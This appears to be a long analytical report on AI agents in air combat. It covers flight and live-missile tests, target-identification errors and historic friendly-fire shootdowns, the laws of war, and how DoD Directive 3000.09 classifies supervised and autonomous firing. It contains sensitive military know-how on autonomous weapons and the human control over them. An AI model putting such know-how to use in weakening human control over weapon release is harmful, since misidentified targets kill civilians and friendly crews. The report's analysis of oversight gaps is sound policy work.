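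The X-62A is a unique test aircraft, but in the VENOM programme DARPA and the Air Force are converting ordinary F-16s, six of them according to TWZ. Smith (2026) reports in *AI Agent Flies Modified F-16 in DARPA, Air Force VENOM Test*, based on a DARPA announcement, that an agent flew one for the first time in July 2026. The conversion connects the agent to the aircraft's flight controls and sensors without changing its core software, and a pilot on board can take over with a switch. The AIR agents, which have so far fought only in simulation, will use the VENOM aircraft for live tests with several aircraft. The July flight showed that an agent can control the modified F-16, but it did not involve a BVR fight.

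Sweden has tested agents on the Gripen E, a fighter already in production. In June 2025, the aircraft flew with Centaur, an agent from the German company Helsing. FlightGlobal's *Saab hails AI agent trial as BVR game-changer for Gripen E* reports that Saab, which builds the aircraft, claimed to be the first in the world to use an installed AI agent in BVR engagements during flight trials. Whether it was the first depends on the definition, because Lockheed Martin's agent had practised supporting and evading missiles in flight a year earlier, though in a training aircraft and against a virtual opponent.

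In November 2026, Saab announced flights of its own agent. According to Airforce Technology, Saab says the agent trained in simulation and then controlled a Gripen E in BVR scenarios, without requiring a special experimental version of the aircraft. Saab plans to add more tasks and test the agents in a wider range of situations. Its published claims include no win rate, comparison with a human pilot or account of failures, so they do not show how well the agent fights.

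### Live missiles from uncrewed aircraft

The Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme is developing uncrewed jets to fly with the US Air Force's crewed fighters. In July 2026, one of these jets, Anduril's YFQ-44A, fired a real AIM-120 over the Mojave Desert at a "digital target" that existed only as data. *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (U.S. Air Force, 2026) states that a human operator makes every decision to release a weapon, but it also quotes a general who says the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

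Anduril's account of the shot explains how both can be true. In Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026), a company vice president says that the aircraft's software received a target track, an operator ordered the aircraft to engage and the aircraft fired. On this account, the human decided to engage and the software carried out the decision. Because the track came from outside the aircraft, the shot did not test whether the drone could find or identify a target.

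The Air Force's chief of staff told Breaking Defense that the missile was "tracking the target". A missile's radar cannot detect an aircraft that exists only as data, so he presumably meant that the missile followed the data it received. The shot could test the release, the link between aircraft and missile, and perhaps the early part of the flight, but not whether the missile's radar would find a real aircraft or whether the missile would hit one.

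General Atomics' YFQ-42A followed in November, firing another AIM-120 at a digital target (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). This test used the aircraft's internal weapons bay, which helps keep its radar signature small (Rogoway, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*). Airforce Technology adds that earlier flights with inert missiles had checked the aircraft's handling, its data link and whether it carried out operators' commands precisely. Earlier in the year, one YFQ-42A had crashed in the California desert, and flights of the type stopped for about a month. Breaking Defense gives no cause, so the crash is not evidence for or against the drone's autonomy software.

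Two other countries have fired at real targets. In December 2025, an Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat hit a fighter-class target drone with an AIM-120, according to Breaking Defense. Rogoway also mentions that Turkey's Kizilelma shot down an aerial target with a radar-guided missile in a test. These firings tested the missile more fully than the American shots did, because a real target had to be found and hit. They are weaker evidence about autonomy, since a remote operator and conventional software could have done everything the brief reports describe.

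The next American test is an exercise called Emerald Flag. *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that two drones of each type had flown from Nevada to Florida for it by 3 December 2026. In September, an officer from the unit preparing the drones for service said the exercise would be small and would be the drones' first live demonstration of the whole chain of steps alongside crewed fighters. He wanted to know, among other things, whether the button that designates a target works properly. No results were public by 3 December.

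### Who did what in each test

A dash in the table means that the detail is unconfirmed.

| Test | Who steered | Who ordered fire | Target | Sensor data | Missile | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A dogfight, 2023 | Agent | No live shot | Real F-16 | Exchanged with the F-16 | None | Kohler (Air Force), TWZ |
| L-29 intercepts, 2024 | Agent | — | Virtual | — | Simulated | Lockheed Martin (company claim) |
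| Gripen E with Centaur, June 2025 | Agent | — | — | — | — | FlightGlobal, from Saab (company claim) |
| X-62A, Have Remy, 2025 | Agent | No shot by the aircraft | None | Simulated | Simulated, incoming | Aerospace America, from participants |
| MQ-28, December 2025 | — | — | Real drone | — | Real | Breaking Defense |
| Kizilelma | — | — | Real | — | Real | Rogoway |
| X-62A, Have Heat, April 2026 | Agent | No shot described | Real T-38 | Live infrared | None | Kohler (Air Force), Lockheed Martin |
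| VENOM F-16, July 2026 | Agent | No shot described | — | — | None described | Smith, from DARPA |
| YFQ-44A, July 2026 | — | Human operator | Digital | Track supplied to the drone | Real | U.S. Air Force, Anduril |
| Gripen E with Saab's agent, announced November 2026 | Agent | — | — | — | — | Airforce Technology, from Saab (company claim) |
| YFQ-42A, November 2026 | — | Human operator, under Air Force policy | Digital | — | Real | Stassis, Rogoway |

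No test in the table is confirmed to have combined a learned policy, live sensor data, a real target and a real missile. Have Heat used live sensor data and a real target, and may have used a learned policy. The Australian and Turkish firings used real missiles against real targets.

Reinforcement learning is confirmed only for Lockheed Martin's entry in the AlphaDogfight Trials, which flew only in simulation. For the X-62A dogfights, the Air Force uses the term machine learning, which also covers learning from examples. The agents in Have Remy, the L-29 and Saab's own Gripen trial learned or practised in simulation before they flew. Saab describes agents that use the results of simulated flights to improve their decisions against defined objectives. This sounds like reinforcement learning, but Saab's reported claims do not use the term. The method remains unconfirmed for Centaur, Have Heat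 and the VENOM F-16.

It is unconfirmed whether a learned policy had any part in the missile shots by the four uncrewed aircraft. Conventional software can receive a target track, wait for an operator's order and release a missile, so these firings are not evidence that agents trained like those in BVR Sim or B-ACE can fight with real weapons.

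## Identifying a target that cannot be seen

No published account of a flight test describes an agent identifying whose aircraft it was approaching. In a real fight, someone has to do this before deciding whether to engage, usually from a track and a few radio signals. Official inquiries into three shootdowns describe trained crews who misidentified the aircraft while other people on their own side had better information.

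### From an echo to a hostile contact

Detection establishes that something is there. Classification establishes what kind of object it is, such as an airliner, a cruise missile or an F-14, and identification establishes whether it is friendly, neutral or an enemy. Declaring it hostile is a judgment, made by someone with the authority to do so, that it meets the conditions in the rules of engagement for treating it as a threat.

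In 1988, the US Navy and Iran both flew the F-14, so a US crew over the Persian Gulf that correctly classified a contact as an F-14 still did not know whose it was. An Iranian F-14 was not automatically hostile, because the two countries were not formally at war. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), US commanders could fire first if an aircraft showed hostile intent. Judging intent requires evidence of what the aircraft is doing, as well as its type and owner.

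### Clues to identity

The quickest check is an identification friend or foe (IFF) system, in which an interrogator sends a coded radio signal and a transponder on the other aircraft replies automatically. Airliners and military aircraft both use Mode III, while Mode II is military. Mode 5 is encrypted, so only friendly forces can reply to it. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, an article on a naval blog, describes Mode 5 as the last check before a ship fires. The missile system on the US cruiser Gettysburg, for example, will not fire at an aircraft that has given a valid Mode 5 reply.

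Receivers can also pick up the other aircraft's radar, whose frequency and pulse pattern often point to a particular type. Some radars can recognise an engine from how its spinning blades alter the echo. But receivers cannot detect a radar that is switched off, and opposing countries may fly the same equipment.

Flight behaviour and origin are weaker clues. An airliner usually climbs to its cruising height and follows an air corridor, while an attacker may descend and speed up toward its target. But an attacker can use a corridor too, and in 1988 corridors covered more than half of the Persian Gulf. Knowing where a contact took off helps less if airliners and fighters share the airfield.

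Other crews may already have identified the target. Link 16, a data link that US and allied forces share, carries the positions of friendly aircraft and the tracks that others have identified. It can also spread a mistaken identification to everyone who receives the data.

### Why a missing reply does not prove hostility

A wrong code or a faulty interrogator, like a broken transponder, can keep a friendly aircraft from being recognised. Airliners can't reply to encrypted military interrogations. In an invented example, 100 tracks include 5 enemies, 60 friendly military aircraft and 35 airliners, and 5 per cent of the friendly replies fail. The 5 enemies, 3 of the friendly aircraft and all 35 airliners then give no friendly reply, so only about 12 per cent of those 43 tracks are hostile.

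Rules of engagement determine how much more evidence a crew needs, and the standard has varied widely. Over northern Iraq in 1994, US fighter pilots who got no reply had to inspect the aircraft visually and report it to a command team aboard an AWACS radar aircraft. In the Persian Gulf in 1988, US ships warned unknown aircraft by radio and could fire if they judged that one showed hostile intent. In the Red Sea in 2024, according to Station HYPO, ships defending a carrier group under attack were tasked with killing anything "not positively identified as friendly". A demanding standard takes time to meet, and a ship that waits for proof may be hit if the contact is a cruise missile.

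### AI-assisted identification in the F-35

Lockheed Martin (2026) announced in February that it had tested a machine-learning model for combat identification in an F-35 flying from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. The project, called Overwatch, added the model to the software that combines the jet's sensor data. According to The Aviationist's *F-35 Tested with AI-Enhanced Combat Identification Capability* (2026), the project was meant to help pilots identify unknown emitters (sources of radar or radio signals). In flight, the model resolved ambiguities among emitters and put its own identification on the pilot's display. Engineers then labelled new emitters, retrained the model within minutes and loaded the new version for the next flight.

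As described, much of the model's work is classification. Identifying which radar is transmitting narrows down the type of aircraft, but doesn't always reveal whose it is. Lockheed Martin says the model improved the pilot's awareness and shortened decision times. The test is evidence that such a model can run in flight, but the company gives no accuracy figures.

Accuracy against a real enemy would be hard to measure. Semafor's *Fighter jet uses AI to better identify targets for the first time* (2026) cites an unnamed 2025 report, which warned that military AI can be unreliable for lack of good training data, because unfriendly countries hide what their aircraft can do. An air force can freely record its own aircraft and passing airliners, but it may have few or no recordings of the radar settings an enemy saves for war, which the model most needs to recognise. Rapid retraining helps once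 a jet has recorded such a signal, but someone has to label the recording correctly, and any mistake in the label will affect every aircraft that loads the new version.

### What a 98 per cent classifier gets wrong

If hostile aircraft are rare, even an accurate classifier will be wrong about many of the tracks it flags as hostile. Suppose that 5 per cent of tracks are hostile, and that the classifier flags 98 per cent of the hostile tracks and 2 per cent of the others. Out of 1,000 tracks, 50 are hostile, and the classifier flags 49 of them. It also flags 19 of the other 950. Only 49 of the 68 flagged tracks, or 72 per cent, are hostile.

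If h is the share of tracks that are hostile, the chance that a flagged track is hostile is

0.98h / (0.98h + 0.02(1 − h)).

| Share of tracks that are hostile | Hostile tracks flagged, per 1,000 tracks | Other tracks flagged | Flagged tracks that are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| 1% | 10 | 20 | 33% |
| 5% | 49 | 19 | 72% |
| 20% | 196 | 16 | 92% |
| 50% | 490 | 10 | 98% |

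The last column reaches 98 per cent only when half of all tracks are hostile. A trial with equal numbers of hostile and harmless aircraft would therefore make the flags look far more reliable than they would be on a patrol near an airline route. In the earlier example where destroying a neutral aircraft loses 9 points and destroying an enemy gains 1, an agent should fire only if it is more than 92.5 per cent certain that the target is hostile. With this classifier, a flag alone is enough for that only if at least one track in five is hostile.

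The classifier is much better at clearing aircraft than at accusing them. Of the 932 tracks it does not flag, only one is hostile.

A small increase in false alarms makes the classifier's flags much less reliable. If it flagged 4 per cent of harmless tracks instead of 2, only 56 per cent of its flags would be correct. With the false-alarm rate still at 2 per cent, it would have to miss half of all hostile aircraft before its flags became that unreliable. Testers therefore need enough harmless aircraft in a trial to tell a 2 per cent rate from a 4 per cent one, including unusual cases such as a friendly jet with a faulty transponder.

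Other evidence can make up for a weak flag. If a second classifier with the same error rates also flags the track, the chance that it is hostile rises from 72 to 99 per cent, provided that the two classifiers make their mistakes independently. Classifiers that both treat a missing IFF reply as suspicious do not meet this condition, because they are likely to wrongly flag the same friendly aircraft.

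### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that fighters also used, and flew toward the ship. One of the crew queried the aircraft's transponder, saw a military reply and reported an F-14. About seven minutes passed between first detection and the decision to fire, and the captain knew of the possible threat for about four of them.

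| What the captain heard | What the inquiry found |
|---|---|
| The aircraft was sending a transponder code that Iranian F-14s used | The airliner sent only a Mode III reply; the military code appeared once or twice and may have come from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas |
| It had left its route and was moving into an attack position | It was inside a 20-mile-wide air corridor, 3 or 4 miles from the centre line |
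| It was descending | It was climbing, and was above 13,000 feet when the cruiser fired |
| It was not answering radio warnings | This was true |

The cruiser's radar had measured the climb correctly, but the captain's large screens could not show altitude in real time, so he relied on spoken reports. A petty officer reported a descent, and the captain's adviser on air threats passed this on without checking the console in front of him. A medical team that assisted the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people who expect an attack reject information that does not fit.

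The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* describes another, simpler source of confusion. The captain of the Vincennes asked about the airliner using a track number that the computer had since reassigned to a US Navy jet. He was told that the track was descending, which was true of the jet. The history also reports that the captain of USS Sides, another US warship nearby, saw that the contact was climbing and emitting no F-14 radar signals, and judged it to be an airliner. He assumed that the Vincennes had better information and didn't pass on his assessment.

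Two senior reviewers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. General Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that the captain would have fired anyway, because without the F-14 label the contact would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and he would have had to treat it the same way. If Crowe was right, the crew would have needed positive evidence within a few minutes that the airliner was civilian.

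Crowe had a stake in the question because he had repeated the mistakes in public. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that he first said the airliner was diving and outside its usual corridor.

### The Black Hawks over Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two US F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the US Congress's audit office, describes how the F-15 pilots tried to identify them. The pilots interrogated the contacts electronically, got no consistent reply and twice reported them to the AWACS crew. Each pilot then made a single pass, at a speed and distance that made the markings hard to see. The lead pilot mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi Hinds. His wingman could not confirm this but did not say so when asked.

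The AWACS crew knew that Black Hawks were in the area but did not tell the pilots. The command team on board had the authority to stop the attack. The helicopters posed no threat to the pilots, and officials told GAO that there was no need for haste.

Investigators never settled why the IFF check failed. The president of the accident board blamed a wrong code in the helicopters, but a later Air Force analysis found that the F-15s should have received a reply in some interrogation sequences whatever code the helicopters used. The pilots also made a visual check, which is not available in BVR combat, and it left them unjustifiably confident in a wrong identification.

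### The Gettysburg and its own carrier's jets

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser Gettysburg fired missiles at two Super Hornet fighters that were returning to the US carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members had ejected, and the other narrowly missed the second jet. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni group that had been attacking the ships.

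According to the Navy investigation quoted in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the cruiser's IFF system had failed repeatedly, Link 16 kept dropping out, and the sailors on watch did not know that the IFF was not working. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that observers on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had landed. If that had been true, nearly every aircraft still approaching would have been hostile, and a missing IFF reply would have seemed to confirm it. A missile system that does not fire at aircraft sending a Mode 5 reply protects a friendly jet only if it receives the reply.

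The investigation held the crew responsible despite the faults. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists poor joint training and weak cooperation within the group as contributing causes. Task & Purpose quotes the finding that people across the group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". The investigation called the captain's decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent".

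The Gettysburg lacked information that others on its side had, just as the shooters in 1988 and 1994 lacked information that the crews of the Sides and the AWACS had. An AI classifier aboard the Gettysburg would have needed that information too. If it had relied on the missing IFF replies and the belief that all friendly aircraft had landed, it could have made the same mistake.

On 2 March 2026, during the US war with Iran, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es over Kuwait, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). Unnamed sources cited in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* said that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible. These early accounts don't explain how the misidentification happened.

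### What the law asks of an attacker

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets out the main duties that the law of armed conflict places on people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack. The United States has not ratified it but accepts its basic principles as customary law. The treaty's detailed rules on attacks mainly protect civilians on land, but it separately requires "all reasonable precautions" in air combat to avoid civilian deaths and damage to civilian objects.

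Under the rule of distinction, an attacker may aim only at military objectives, such as an enemy fighter, and not at an airliner on an ordinary passenger flight. The rule protects civilians but not the attacker's own forces, so preventing friendly fire like the Gettysburg's depends on rules of engagement and procedures.

The required precautions include doing everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, but the law sets no percentage for how certain an attacker must be. What is feasible depends on the time and information available, so a pilot who can safely wait and ask an AWACS crew about a contact has less excuse for a mistake than one with seconds to act. An agent that rushes to fire first may leave its operators less time to check the target. An attacker must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective,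 but after launch a BVR crew may only be able to stop supporting the missile.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. A pilot might identify an enemy fighter correctly and still have to hold fire because an airliner is close enough for the missile's seeker to lock onto it instead, or because the wreckage would fall on a town.

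A kill-probability score estimates whether the missile will destroy whatever it is aimed at, so it does not address distinction. An airliner flying straight would be an easy target. Suppose a track has a 72 per cent chance of being hostile and a missile has a 90 per cent chance of destroying it. The shot then has a 65 per cent chance of destroying an enemy and a 25 per cent chance of destroying something else, and a better missile would raise both figures.

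The score does not verify the target either. It can help a commander compare weapons and estimate the military advantage of a shot, but it does not account for the civilian harm that proportionality requires the commander to weigh against that advantage.

The Protocol also requires states to review any new weapon they develop or acquire, to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States conducts such reviews under its own policy. For a weapon that depends on learned software, reviewers would need to know how often the software misidentifies aircraft and under what conditions, which a kill-probability score does not measure.

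Retraining makes the review harder. If engineers update an identification model between two flights, as they did in the F-35 test, the error rates that reviewers examined may no longer apply. The Protocol does not specify how much a weapon's software can change before the state has to review the weapon again.

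## Decision support, supervised firing and autonomous firing

The law of armed conflict requires the people who decide on an attack to check the target. When software contributes to the decision, it can be unclear who those people are and what they decided. It helps to separate the roles software can play according to what a human has decided by the time the missile leaves the aircraft.

In a crewed fighter today, the pilot decides when to fire each missile and at which aircraft. Software that advises the pilot on this provides decision support. A human may instead choose only which aircraft to attack and let the software decide when to fire. In supervised firing, the human allows the machine to attack aircraft of a certain description and watches to stop it if necessary. In unsupervised firing, the human gives the same permission, but no one can step in afterwards.

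### The loop phrases and Directive 3000.09

Officials and journalists often describe these roles by the human's place in a "loop", the repeated cycle of observing, deciding and acting. If a human is in the loop, the weapon can't fire until the human acts. A human on the loop watches the weapon and can stop it. If the human is out of the loop, the weapon can fire without human action, and no human is watching to stop it.

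"Decision support", "supervised firing" and "autonomous firing" have no fixed meaning, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems either. The US Department of Defense sets out its own definitions in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised system is an autonomous one designed to let operators step in and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

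| Role of the software | What a human has decided at launch | Loop phrase | Term in the directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | To fire at this aircraft now | In the loop | Semi-autonomous |
| Firing at an approved target | That this aircraft may be attacked | Usually in the loop | Semi-autonomous |
| Supervised firing | That the machine may attack aircraft of a certain description | On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous |
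| Unsupervised firing | The same | Out of the loop | Autonomous |

Under the directive, then, a weapon with a human on the loop is still an autonomous weapon. The directive also defines an operator as a person, so one program can't count as the operator of another.

Public statements often blur these terms. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a statement that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator "has always been in the loop". Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, had already called the requirement for a human in the loop a myth. The directive's text supports him, since neither its policy nor its definitions mention a loop.

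The military's targeting doctrine uses "human in the loop" in yet another sense. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the version approved in April 2026 describes these systems as those in which "a human initiates actions". It also envisions systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor them. A pilot who orders a drone to attack every hostile aircraft in an area has initiated an action without selecting any target. That pilot could therefore be in the loop under the doctrine even though the drone is an autonomous weapon under the directive.

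The definitions may soon change. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive. The deadline passed in early September, but news searches up to 2 December found no report of a new version, so the definitions used here are those of January 2023.

### How precise the definitions are

In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in July by the law and policy journal Just Security, Tan (2026) argues that the Pentagon should clarify its definitions rather than replace them. His main example is the "specific target group" that an operator may select for a semi-autonomous weapon. One such group, according to the directive, is "a particular flight of enemy aircraft". Tan infers from the word "particular" that a description as broad as "any armored vehicle"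 might not qualify, but objects that the Pentagon has not made clear how narrow the group must be.

The directive is clearer on this point than Tan suggests. A general class of targets does not count as a group, and neither does a specific type, such as one model of aircraft. An order to attack the four F-14s on the screen therefore selects a group, but an order to attack any F-14 does not. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, considers this the most significant clarification in the 2023 version. He led the working group that drafted the original directive in 2012 and acknowledges that the term had caused considerable confusion.

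In another of Tan's examples, a brigade sends a drone swarm to attack a formation of tanks that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Tan considers it unclear whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one.

The tanks are still the ones the operator selected, so scattering does not by itself cancel the choice. But if the drones can't tell them from other tanks nearby, they will in practice attack any tank in the area, which is a general class. The directive requires a weapon to stop or obtain further input if it can't complete its engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. In Tan's example, this rule helps only if the commander has made clear whether a scattered formation is still a target.

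Aircraft can scatter much faster than tanks. If a flight of four splits into two pairs that fly in opposite directions at 300 metres per second, the pairs are 36 km apart after one minute. If the drone's radar loses one pair for 20 seconds and then finds two aircraft roughly where that pair should be, the software has to estimate whether they are the same aircraft. The directive sets no minimum confidence for that match.

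Tan also worries about software that plans attacks and assigns targets across many weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from a Washington research institute, proposes extending the definition of an autonomous weapon to such software. The definition would cover any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether the agent is inside a munition or commands one from elsewhere.

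Suppose software on the ground assigns a track to a drone, and the drone fires at it without anyone having approved the target. By itself, the drone does not meet the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, because it can't select targets, or of a semi-autonomous one, because no operator selected the target. One of the definitions would apply if the ground software counted as part of the weapon system. The directive does not settle whether it counts, because it leaves the definition of "weapon system" to a separate military dictionary.

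CSIS's proposal is less convincing where it extends the directive to any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill". That could include the identification model that Lockheed Martin tested in an F-35, although the model neither selected targets nor fired at them. Errors in such a model can be fatal, but rules about who selects the target would do little to prevent them.

### Who selected the target?

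The definitions work well when a pilot chooses one aircraft and fires at it immediately. They are harder to apply when time passes between the human's decision and the shot, or when software narrows the options before the human chooses.

| What happened | Who selected the aircraft | Term in the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Software showed "shoot" and the pilot pressed the trigger | The pilot, on the software's advice | Semi-autonomous |
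| The pilot approved one track and the drone chose the moment | The pilot | Semi-autonomous |
| The pilot approved every hostile aircraft in an area for ten minutes | The software, unless the pilot meant particular aircraft | Autonomous, and operator-supervised if the pilot can stop it |
| The link failed after the pilot approved one track | The pilot | Semi-autonomous |
| The missile's seeker locked on to an aircraft the pilot had not approved | No human | Semi-autonomous |

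When software shows "shoot" and the pilot presses the trigger, the pilot makes the engagement decision. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track, identify and point out potential targets, as long as the operator controls which ones to engage. But the Department of Defense defines target selection as identifying a target for engagement, which is close to what the software did before the pilot acted. If the software chose one of six tracks to display, the pilot decided only whether to fire at that one. The definitions do not require the pilot to have seen the other five tracks or the evidence for the recommendation. A pilot who presses the trigger at once therefore has the same formal role as one who first checks the track with a controller.

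If the pilot approves one track and the drone chooses when to fire at it, the weapon is semi-autonomous under the directive because the pilot has still selected the target. The directive lists "timing of when to fire" among the functions that software may perform in such a weapon.

The approval may be out of date by the time the drone fires. Suppose the pilot approves a shot at 80 km, the two aircraft are closing at 600 metres per second, and the drone waits to fire until they are 40 km apart. The wait lasts 67 seconds, long enough for the target to turn for home or for an airliner to fly into the area behind it. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon doesn't specify when an approval expires.

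The pilot's approval also applies to a track number, which can come to refer to a different aircraft, as happened aboard the USS Vincennes. If two aircraft cross paths and the tracking software confuses them, the drone may fire at one the pilot never chose, even though the approved track number has not changed.

A pilot who approves attacks on every hostile aircraft in an area may be selecting a specific group, such as the four aircraft of an enemy flight already there. If the approval instead covers anything that software labels hostile during the next ten minutes, the pilot has approved a general class, and the software selects each target. An aircraft flying at 300 metres per second travels 180 km in that time, so the drone could attack one that was far outside its radar range when the pilot gave the approval.

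Limits on time and area do not make the weapon semi-autonomous. They reduce the number of aircraft the drone might attack, but the software still chooses among those that remain. Scharre points out that the directive also requires such limits on any autonomous weapon the department fields.

The answer is less certain if a human controller, rather than software, labels each new aircraft hostile. A person has then assessed every target, but may not know that the label will cause a drone to fire. A controller who does know is much closer to selecting the target. The controller also may not count as an operator, because the directive defines an operator as someone who operates a platform or weapon system.

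Supervision adds little if the pilot has no time to object. An agent in B-ACE can request a shot at any of its one-second steps, and the missile launches almost immediately. No one can recall the missile after launch, so designers would have to add a delay between the request and the launch to give a human time to stop the shot.

In supervised firing, the drone fires unless the pilot stops it. A pilot who is distracted, or whose radio link has failed, therefore has the same effect as one who agrees with the shot. A drone that needs approval for each target does not fire if the pilot fails to respond.

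If the link fails after the pilot has approved one track, the pilot's choice of target stands, but the pilot can no longer withdraw it. The 2023 directive has no separate rule for a lost link. It lists communications problems and jamming among the causes of failure, and its rule about stopping or obtaining further input applies when a weapon can't keep to its intended limits. If an approval lasts 60 seconds and the link fails after ten, the drone could still fire during the remaining 50 without breaking that rule, unless its orders forbid firing without a working link.

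A supervised drone that loses its link can keep selecting new targets with nobody able to stop it. It might still count as operator-supervised, because the definition depends on how engineers designed the system, not on whether the link works. Designers can prevent unsupervised firing by making the drone hold fire whenever it loses its link.

Under the directive, missiles that find their target after launch count as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that "maximize the probability" that only the selected targets will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. If the seeker still locks on to an aircraft that no human selected, the directive classes the result as an unintended engagement, but the missile does not become an autonomous weapon.

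Maximising a probability does not guarantee that it reaches any particular level. Good procedures might make it almost impossible for a missile to lock onto the wrong target over an empty sea, while the best available procedures might still leave a one-in-five chance of this near an airline route. The missile would arguably count as semi-autonomous in both places.

If blue turns away and stops supporting the missile 20 seconds before the seeker switches on, the seeker may find a different aircraft, because a target flying at 300 metres per second covers 6 km in that time. An agent that steers blue after a human has fired can therefore affect which aircraft the missile hits.

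### What "pilot-defined parameters" would have to contain

In its release about the July 2026 live shot by a Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), the U.S. Air Force says the decision to release a weapon rests "exclusively with a human operator", but also that the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

Both statements can be true if a human orders the shot and the drone then carries it out, as in Anduril's account of the test. But "parameters" could also describe the circumstances in which the drone may fire on its own. A pilot could define the limits in both of these invented orders:

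- Fire one missile at track 14 within 60 seconds, if the estimated probability of kill reaches 0.6.
- Fire at any hostile aircraft that enters this area in the next ten minutes.

The pilot selects the target under the first order, and the software selects it under the second. The U.S. Air Force also states that these aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons" and calls them semi-autonomous. If the Air Force uses these words as the directive does, its statement rules out the second order.

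Even the first order is hard to reconcile with leaving the release decision exclusively to a human. Suppose the drone waits 40 seconds until the estimate reaches 0.6 and then fires. The pilot authorised the shot, but the software determined when it happened. If the estimate had stayed at 0.5, the drone would not have fired. The directive permits this, but the Air Force's wording, read strictly, would require a human command that leads directly to the launch.

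The Air Force may have meant only that a human always selects the target and authorises the attack. In that looser sense, both statements can hold only if the parameters identify particular aircraft. Keeping the shot close to what the pilot intended would require several other limits.

| Parameter | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Particular tracks | The drone selects its own targets |
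| Number of missiles | It fires again after a miss without a new decision |
| Time limit | It fires after the situation has changed |
| Conditions that cancel the approval, such as a doubtful track | It fires at a different aircraft under the same track number |
| Minimum distance from other aircraft | The missile's seeker finds an airliner instead |
| What to do if the link fails | It continues although the pilot can't withdraw the approval |

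The required probability of kill does not replace any of these, because it does not depend on whether the target is an enemy.

The release does not list the parameters, so it is unclear which limits the drone's software enforces. The Air Force describes the operator as in command "at all times", which would be literally true only if the link never failed. While the link is down, the pilot's remaining control depends on the instructions the drone received beforehand.

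### One policy in several roles

Suppose engineers install a policy trained in B-ACE in an aircraft. At each step, the policy outputs movement commands and a fire signal, f, which is 1 when it requests a shot and 0 otherwise. The effect of that signal depends on software outside the neural network.

| Role | When a missile leaves |
|---|---|
| Decision support | The pilot presses the trigger; f = 1 only displays "shoot" |
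| Firing at an approved target | f = 1 and the target is on the pilot's list of approved tracks |
| Supervised firing | f = 1 and the operator does not object within ten seconds |
| Unsupervised firing | f = 1 |

The network's weights are the same in every row. In B-ACE, the simulator chooses the target, not the policy. In a real aircraft, a person or another program would have to choose it, and under the directive, whether the weapon is autonomous depends largely on which of them does. Reinforcement learning therefore does not by itself make an aircraft an autonomous weapon system, and conventional software can make it one.

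However, the policy may perform differently in each role because its training did not include a ten-second wait for objections. Its win rate without supervision is poor evidence of how well it would perform with a supervisor, so engineers would need to test it again and perhaps retrain it.

In the table, changing the objection period from ten seconds to zero would turn supervised firing into unsupervised firing. Scharre cites two existing weapons that can operate at different levels of autonomy, the Aegis combat system on US Navy ships and the Army's Patriot air defence system. He explains that a weapon with an autonomous mode is subject to the rules for autonomous weapons even if it also has a semi-autonomous mode.

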